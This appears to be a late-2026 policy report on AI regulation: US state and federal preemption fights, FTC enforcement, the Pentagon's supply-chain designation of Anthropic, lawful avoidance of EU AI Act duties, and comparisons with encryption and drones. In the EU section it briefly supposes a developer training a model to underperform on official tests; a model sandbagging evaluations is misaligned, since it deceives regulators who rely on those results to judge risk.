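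Colorado scaled back its 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, but the state changed the law before any court ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added pressure, but Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original Act, and legislators had already postponed it.

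On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The FTC's theory is that a developer that changes accurate outputs to satisfy a state's discrimination law may be deceiving its customers. But a developer could comply with both laws by telling customers about the change. A policy statement also doesn't bind judges, who since *Loper Bright* decide for themselves what a statute means. EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

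### Congress moves from a ceiling to a floor

Only Congress can settle by statute who regulates AI models. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would impose a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use models.

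The distinction between development and use may be hard to apply. If a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm, for example, it is regulating a product in use, but the developer may have to change how it trains the model to comply.

The draft would have replaced the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws with similar federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish frameworks covering risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They could have owed up to $1 million a day for violations, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce the standards. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. As written, this was stricter than California's law, which does not require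 audits.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reports, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the existing minimum into a federal maximum. Lawyers call this ceiling preemption, because states could not adopt stricter rules even if new dangers appeared. Floor preemption replaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force.

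On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the June draft. Its duties vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules for companies that deploy AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

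According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats won the November midterms and will control both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan published a new explanation of the FRONTIER Act that called for floor preemption. Under that approach, a state such as Illinois could keep its audits if they protected people better than the federal ones, which reverses the effect of the June draft. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, one requires faster reporting and the other tougher audits.

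The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump can also veto a version that preserves strict state laws, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Smith expects the midterms to leave the patchwork in place, although they could still lead to a federal standard.

### The FTC uses consumer law, then pulls back

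The FTC can act against AI companies that deceive their customers without a new statute. In September 2024 it announced five cases as part of Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Three others were against businesses that promised customers large profits from online shops, partly by claiming to use AI.

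The fifth case, against Rytr, was more ambitious. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review, some of it based on nothing the user had supplied. The FTC argued that Rytr was giving its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and ordered the company to stop offering the review feature. Two Republican commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, objected that the FTC was treating a tool with lawful uses as illegal because some customers might misuse it.

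Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC in January 2025. That July, the White House directed the agency in its AI Action Plan to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. In December the FTC set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law. Rytr had no reason to appeal, and a shopper misled by a fake review would have struggled to show a right to sue over the decision.

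The FTC continued to police false advertising. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had claimed 98% accuracy for its detector of AI-written text, although the tool was only 53% accurate on ordinary writing in a test. But the FTC abandoned the attempt to hold a toolmaker responsible for what its customers might do. That responsibility matters most for general-purpose models, which can help with fraud, hacking and many other harms.

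The state laws could still make consumer law more important for frontier developers. A company that publishes a safety framework is making public promises, and the FTC might treat a broken promise as deception. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is harder for a safeguard against a distant catastrophe than for a claim about accuracy.

### The Pentagon designates Anthropic

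Government buyers can demand terms that no regulator could impose, because a company can turn down the contract. In 2026, however, the Pentagon treated one company's refusal as a security risk.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

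Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon answered that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said other vendors had not raised these concerns.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

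Hegseth made formal designations under two procurement laws in early March. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March, but had to file in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
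| Court | Federal district court in California | Only the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Present effect | None; the judge set it aside | In force |

Officials have more often used the "supply-chain risk" label against companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The Pentagon also chose a rarely used security law over the ordinary ways of ending a supplier relationship, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

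The Pentagon's security case came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also doubted that the company would keep its software working, citing an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. It also gave the California court evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use.

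Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, and that the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. She also found that Hegseth had no power to make contractors end business unrelated to the military. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

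The D.C. Circuit, however, ruled against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a hidden switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. Any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic was able to respond later.

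Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deceptive conduct rather than restrictions that a supplier openly states and enforces. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking a designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

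The two rulings are compatible as interpretations of different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin's account is more convincing for the ban on all business with Anthropic, since a contractor's use of Claude for unrelated work could hardly disable a weapon. The Pentagon has a better argument for removing Claude from its own systems, because it can't be sure how a supplier will train the next version. But that uncertainty applies to every AI company, and the Pentagon could have dealt with it by buying from someone else.

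Because Hegseth also relied on a second statute, with a broader definition and a different court, losing in California did not end the exclusion. The Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, which is worth much more. The company estimated that the full set of measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

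On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant it. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

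### Who prefers which venue?

OpenAI opposed California's first frontier bill in 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. After California enacted SB 53 that September, OpenAI welcomed the law as a path towards harmonisation with federal rules, and it later supported New York's revised Act. Its preference for federal regulation softened as state regulation became harder to avoid, but the state bills had also become milder. The 2024 California bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

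Anthropic changed its position less. Amodei wrote in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt, and the company endorsed SB 53 in September, though it said it would prefer a federal law. It had a commercial reason to support the bill, since it already published a safety framework and SB 53 would require its competitors to do the same.

The companies' leaders and investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national framework, announced more than $100 million in funding in August 2025. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put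 tens of millions of dollars into committees for state elections, so it evidently expected state legislatures to keep some of their power.

TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association want federal rules to replace state AI laws, but they joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists supporting briefs from civil-liberties groups and from employees of OpenAI and Google. Technology companies generally want a single set of federal rules, but they also want courts to limit what the federal government can do to a supplier.

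Campaign groups mostly defend state regulation of AI, though many would accept a strong federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Trahan's November proposal comes close to meeting that condition, so some of these groups may now view Congress more favourably.

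Changing federal preemption from a ceiling to a floor also gives developers less reason to want a federal bill. A ceiling would have given them one set of rules in exchange for federal audits. Under a floor, they would face the audits and still have to follow any stricter state law, so they might be better off with no bill.

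## How much of the EU AI Act can a firm lawfully avoid?

Firms can reduce their duties under the EU AI Act by changing a product's design, terms of use or launch date, but they can rarely avoid the whole Act and keep their European customers. So far they have gained more from a change in the law than from any loophole. In July 2026, days before many of the rules on high-risk AI were due to apply, the EU postponed them to December 2027 or later.

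### Whom the Act binds

The Act regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring, and gives examples of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring exams. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots.

Most duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system or model (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, which uses someone else's system in its work, has fewer duties.

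The Act binds providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers established there. It also binds providers and deployers elsewhere if people use their system's output in the EU. The Act therefore covers an American recruiter that uses AI to rank candidates for a bank in Paris, even if the software runs only in the United States. According to one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation but create no duties, the rule on output is meant to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation".

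Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A firm therefore has good reason to look for lighter duties, but much stronger reason to stay within the letter of the law.

### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort avoision under the Act into three tiers: staying outside its scope, qualifying for an exemption, and falling into a category with lighter obligations. They reason largely from analogies because hardly anyone had documented such conduct under the Act when they wrote. One analogy is Japan's use of a research exemption in whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Another is mutation-bred crops, although European farmers were already growing these before the EU regulated genetically engineered ones.

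A firm probably cannot avoid the Act by adding a nominal human reviewer. The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy, so the firm could argue that software which only advises a person has none. But the Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which would make little sense if a human reviewer took a system outside its scope. A nominal reviewer would also be a poor safeguard, because people tend to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong.

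The argument is stronger if the reviewer works abroad. The American recruiter could read the AI ranking, write its own shortlist and send only that to Paris. It could then claim that the bank had used a human decision, not the system's output. A court could still look to the Act's recital on circumvention.

The Act exempts systems and models that firms develop solely for scientific research, and it does not clearly exclude commercial laboratories from this exemption. A company could label early product work as research and later use the resulting data or models in a product. The product would still have to comply once it went on sale, so the exemption mostly protects the development stage.

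The open-source exemption is more useful to a company with a finished model. It removes some documentation duties for general-purpose models, but developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Yew and colleagues warned of "open-washing", in which a firm claims the exemption while withholding important parts of its model or restricting how others can use it.

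The Commission has since narrowed that gap. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to developers that charge for commercial use, and generally to those that collect personal data in return for access. Models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable or influential ones, never qualify.

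The Act's distinction between providers and deployers gives a firm one way to take on lighter duties. Suppose a company sells a general chatbot and its terms forbid use in hiring. If a customer uses the chatbot to rank job applicants anyway, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original company normally has to give a new provider documents and technical help, but not if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The provider's duties can then fall on a small firm that knows little about how the model works.

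A provider can also judge for itself whether some of its products are exempt from the high-risk rules. Software in a high-risk field such as hiring is exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. The provider must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. This is probably the easiest way for an ordinary software company to avoid the high-risk rules, since it requires neither a foreign office nor a new design.

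Few cases of these strategies have come to light since Yew and colleagues wrote about them. That is weak evidence that firms won't use them, because the high-risk rules firms would want to avoid do not apply yet.

### Models just under the line

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

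A different threshold applies to a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the company usually becomes a provider itself only if its modification takes more than a third as much computing as training the original model did. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that a modifier's duties cover only its modification.

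A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters.

| What happens | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains the model on 16 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No presumption of systemic risk |
| Developer uses 17 trillion tokens instead | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Presumption applies |
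| Another company modifies the 16-trillion-token model | 3.1 × 10²⁴, or 32% of the original | Below the one-third test |
| The company does slightly more training | 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 34% of the original | Company becomes a provider under the test |

Oddly, the outcome under the two tests can depend on who does the extra training. In the table's third row, the finished model has taken a total of 1.27 × 10²⁵ operations, above the systemic-risk threshold. If the original developer had done the extra training, its model would have crossed that threshold, because the guidelines treat a developer's later work as part of the same model. A separate company that does the same training remains below the one-third threshold.

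The Commission can counter this. One-third is only an indicative figure, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that officials judge case by case whether a change is significant. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It considers the model's capabilities, size and number of users, and presumes a large market impact if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It can also change the threshold, unless Parliament or the national governments object.

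A developer below the threshold therefore avoids the automatic duties but can't be sure of keeping that status. A developer can also end up below the threshold without aiming to. DeepSeek's V3, one of the strongest openly available models of its time, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek had strong reasons unrelated to European law to limit its use of computing.

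Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The Act counts the computing used to generate this training data, but this is usually far less than was used to train the large model. Yew and colleagues add that a developer could train a model to do badly on official tests. That would probably be evasion rather than avoision if the developer presented the results to the Commission as genuine, since the Act penalizes supplying misleading information.

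### What companies have done openly

Apple, Meta and OpenAI all withheld AI products from the EU in 2024, though Apple's and Meta's disputes mostly concerned laws other than the AI Act. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in most of the world that December but did not release it in the EU until about three months later.

Licences can exclude Europeans even when anyone can download the model. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives people living in the EU and companies with their main office there no rights to its image-processing models. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from licences for several of its Hunyuan models.

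The Commission's guidelines give such clauses legal effect. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a developer remains responsible for its model when another firm builds it into a product for the EU, unless the developer explicitly excluded the EU market. If the developer did exclude it, the firm that brings the model to Europe takes on the developer's duties. Tencent's clause seems to fit this rule. Meta's fits less well because it lets Europeans use products that contain the excluded models, which leaves the EU market partly open to them.

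Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but refusing it removes none of the Act's duties, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies.

Signing the code also brings a smaller legal benefit than companies might expect. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that only official technical standards create a presumption that a firm complies, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the first day the Commission could fine the developers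 of these models, so it is too early to say whether refusing the code will disadvantage Meta.

### Changing the rules instead

Some companies asked the EU to change the Act instead of looking for gaps in it. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause that month, but in November it proposed one for the high-risk rules as part of a package to simplify EU digital law.

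The main official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. A company can comply without them, but it has to work out for itself what requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy mean.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The table shows the dates that now apply.

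| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale; unchanged for others |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
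| High-risk uses such as hiring and exam scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* notes that Parliament and the national governments restored some duties the Commission had proposed cutting and added the ban on sexual images. They also kept the database entry for companies that classify their own systems as low-risk, which the Commission had wanted to abolish. However, these companies no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons, so outsiders can see that a firm has claimed the exception but can't easily check why.

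Under the omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk rules will also no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. This is venue shifting within EU law, and it will make little difference if the new requirements are as strict as the old ones. Even then, machine makers will benefit from dealing with a single set of rules and familiar inspectors.

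Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) also describes the changes as keeping the law's main provisions, but presents this as a strength.

A firm can also avoid the high-risk rules by selling early, because the Act does not generally apply to high-risk systems that were already on the market when those rules begin. For example, a company that sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, before the rules begin, can go on selling the same program for years without meeting them, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, in August 2030.

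The original Act had a similar exception, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to use it for hiring software and similar products. The exception also gives them a reason to leave an old system unchanged when making it better and safer would bring it under the rules. Most software companies update their products too often to benefit for long, but a company that rarely changes its product could benefit for many years.

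### Can firms choose their regulator?

National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, and some will have more staff and expertise than others. But a company gains less by basing itself in a lenient country than it could under EU data protection law, because the authorities in each country can investigate AI systems on sale there.

The largest AI companies have even less choice of regulator. The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, already supervised general-purpose models. The omnibus also gave it sole authority over most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Companies in the same group count as one, so a developer can't avoid the AI Office's supervision by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries. A firm that builds its product on another company's model generally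 remains under national supervision.

Firms have more choice among test programmes. By August 2027, each EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, in which firms develop and test AI under official supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage" if national programmes interpret the Act differently. A firm could take a difficult question to the country whose authorities are most likely to give a convenient answer. If it then follows the sandbox's guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act during the tests.

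Ahern also gives reasons why firms may not join a sandbox. A sandbox can't relax the Act's requirements, and taking part does not create a presumption that the finished product complies. Companies may also hesitate to show confidential work to a regulator. These limits make a race to offer lenient sandboxes less likely, but they also make sandboxes less useful to the small firms that need help most.

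The omnibus created another opening that Ahern could not have considered. National governments may now write their own rules for real-world tests of AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and some other products. The rules must meet common safeguards, but no country has to allow the tests. A developer of self-driving vehicles could therefore test in the most welcoming country, much as Uber chose Arizona, and later sell the vehicle across the EU if it gets approval.

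### What it would cost to close the gaps

Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to state that adding a human reviewer or a layer of ordinary software does not take an AI system outside the Act. Such a statement would add little expense in clear cases, but a broad definition could also cover simple programs that have used AI at some early stage. Their makers would then have to pay for compliance without making anyone much safer.

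Another proposal is to use technical standards to specify what an open-source developer must release, which tests it should use and how to count training spread over many computers. Engineers can update a standard more easily than lawmakers can amend a statute. But the high-risk standards are already more than a year late, and the University of Turku article reports criticism that well-resourced technology companies could capture the process. A company that helps write a standard may be able to build a loophole into it.

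Their most demanding proposal is for independent experts, rather than providers, to assess risks. This would directly address firms' ability to classify their own hiring software and similar products. It would also add fees and delays, which would burden small companies most, and the Act's drafters limited outside assessment partly because few assessors had enough experience with AI. Authorities could start more cheaply by using their existing power to request the written reasoning behind a sample of the database entries.

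## How far does AI resemble encryption, biotechnology and drones?

Different parts of the AI industry resemble different older technologies. Model weights spread as easily as encryption software did in the 1990s. Advanced chips are physical goods, like drones, but far fewer factories can make them. A company that hosts a model can monitor its users and turn them away, which sellers of encryption software mostly could not do. Applications such as hiring software are closest to engineered crops, because they fall under whichever older laws cover their uses.

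The table compares the three older technologies with these four parts of AI, from the US government's point of view.

| | Copying | Suppliers | Visibility of use | Foreign availability | Ageing of a fixed threshold | US industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software, 1990s | Almost free | Hundreds | Contents hidden | High | Fast | Dominant |
| Engineered crops | Seeds multiply, but a new variety takes years | A few large firms, many laboratories | Fields visible, small edits often not | High | Slow | Strong |
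| Drones | Needs a factory | Many, but DJI dominates | High | High | Slow | Weak |
| AI chips | Needs the most advanced factories | Very few | Large data centres visible, scattered chips not | Low | Fast | Dominant in design |
| Model weights | Almost free | Few at the frontier | Low once published | High for published weights | Fast | Strong, but behind China in published weights |
| Hosted AI services | Hard without the weights | A few leaders, many smaller hosts | High for the provider | High | Fast | Strong |
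| AI applications | Easy to imitate | Thousands | Varies | High | Few rules use one | Strong |

### Chips have a bottleneck that encryption lacked

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the fast memory and lithography machines chipmakers need. Encryption had no comparable bottleneck, because a good programmer could write a strong cipher on an ordinary computer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can detect computing power, count it and deny people access to it, none of which is easy with data or algorithms.

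Most of the chips are also in one country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Nvidia wants to sell abroad, as software companies did in the 1990s, but it has a weaker case that buyers could simply turn to foreign suppliers, because Huawei makes much less computing power.

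Controls work better on new chips than on those already sold. Barnett thinks governments could track production fairly easily, but smuggled chips leave no formal records. Barnett also notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Even if some chips are smuggled, an export control can therefore slow a rival's training, but it does little to stop people from running a model they already have.

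### Published weights as foreign supply

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

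How far open-weight models trail the leading models depends on what one measures. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the October gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. These figures compare public releases, so they understate the lead of companies with stronger unreleased models.

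The 1990s surveys of foreign encryption products counted what was on sale but did not measure how far it lagged behind American products. The AI figures do measure the lag, so they give a better idea of what a control could achieve. A US ban on publishing American model weights would deny foreigners very little, because they can already download a better Chinese model. Keeping the best closed weights from leaking or being sold abroad protects a lead of several months.

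A few months can matter if defenders use them. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users. If closed models find such flaws half a year earlier, software makers have that time to fix them and get users to install the fixes.

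The foreign supply of weights depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish them. China's proposed export controls would not stop publication, because they exempt technology that a company has already released openly. Even if publication stopped, the existing models would remain in circulation. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett argues that nobody could reliably verify that every copy had been deleted.

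The measures that worked against DJI's drones would not work well against the weights of Chinese AI models, because a downloaded file doesn't pass through customs or emit a radio signal. The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology covers software, so the department could probably stop American companies from selling products built on Chinese models, but stopping private downloads would be much harder.

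American industry is also more divided over AI than it was over encryption. The largest software companies of the 1990s all wanted to export products with stronger encryption. The leading American AI developers mostly sell access to closed models, so limits on open weights would remove some of their cheapest competitors.

### How fast does a compute threshold age?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They measured the cost of answering each question, so the figure excludes the cost of training. The decline partly reflects cheaper chips, companies' pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains.

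A compute threshold depends instead on how much computing it takes to train a model with a given capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that this amount falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold fall takes 1 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years. The table applies this formula to Ho's range and to three other estimates. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

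| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Time until training takes a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, low end | 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, from its capability index | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Ho, best guess | 10 times | 1 year |
| Ho, high end | 50 times | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

By Ho's best guess, a developer could now train a capability with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations if it took 10²⁶ in September 2025, when California adopted that number in SB 53. This is below even the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. At the low end of Ho's range, it would still take about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

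Actual models show the same pattern. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scores 148. Only GPT-4, the weaker of the two, is above the AI Act's threshold, though the European Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5.

These estimates are shaky because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got results ranging from twofold to 400-fold a year with one method, which it called quite unreliable.

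The rate may also differ between large and small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains come from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If so, small developers would gain less from new methods, and a threshold would take longer to become obsolete for them. But the experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so this conclusion requires a long extrapolation.

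Thresholds for encryption exports and AI training become outdated in opposite ways. Companies could export encryption only up to a 40-bit limit, and as computers improved, the permitted products became too weak to sell, so exporters pressed for a higher limit. Limits on chip performance become outdated in the same way as the encryption limit, because a permitted chip falls further behind the best ones each year. A training threshold determines which models the law covers, and over time more powerful models fall below it. Companies have no reason to complain about that, so regulators have to notice the problem and lower the threshold.

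A fixed threshold continues to cover the leading developers because they keep training larger models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year. A training threshold is therefore a reasonable way to identify the biggest companies, but a poor way to track a particular danger, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon.

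Developers can also get more from a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability might need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference with extra computing when people use it. None of the three threshold regimes Ansari reviews, in the EU, the United States and Britain, attaches any duty to this later computing.

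### Who can control a model in use?

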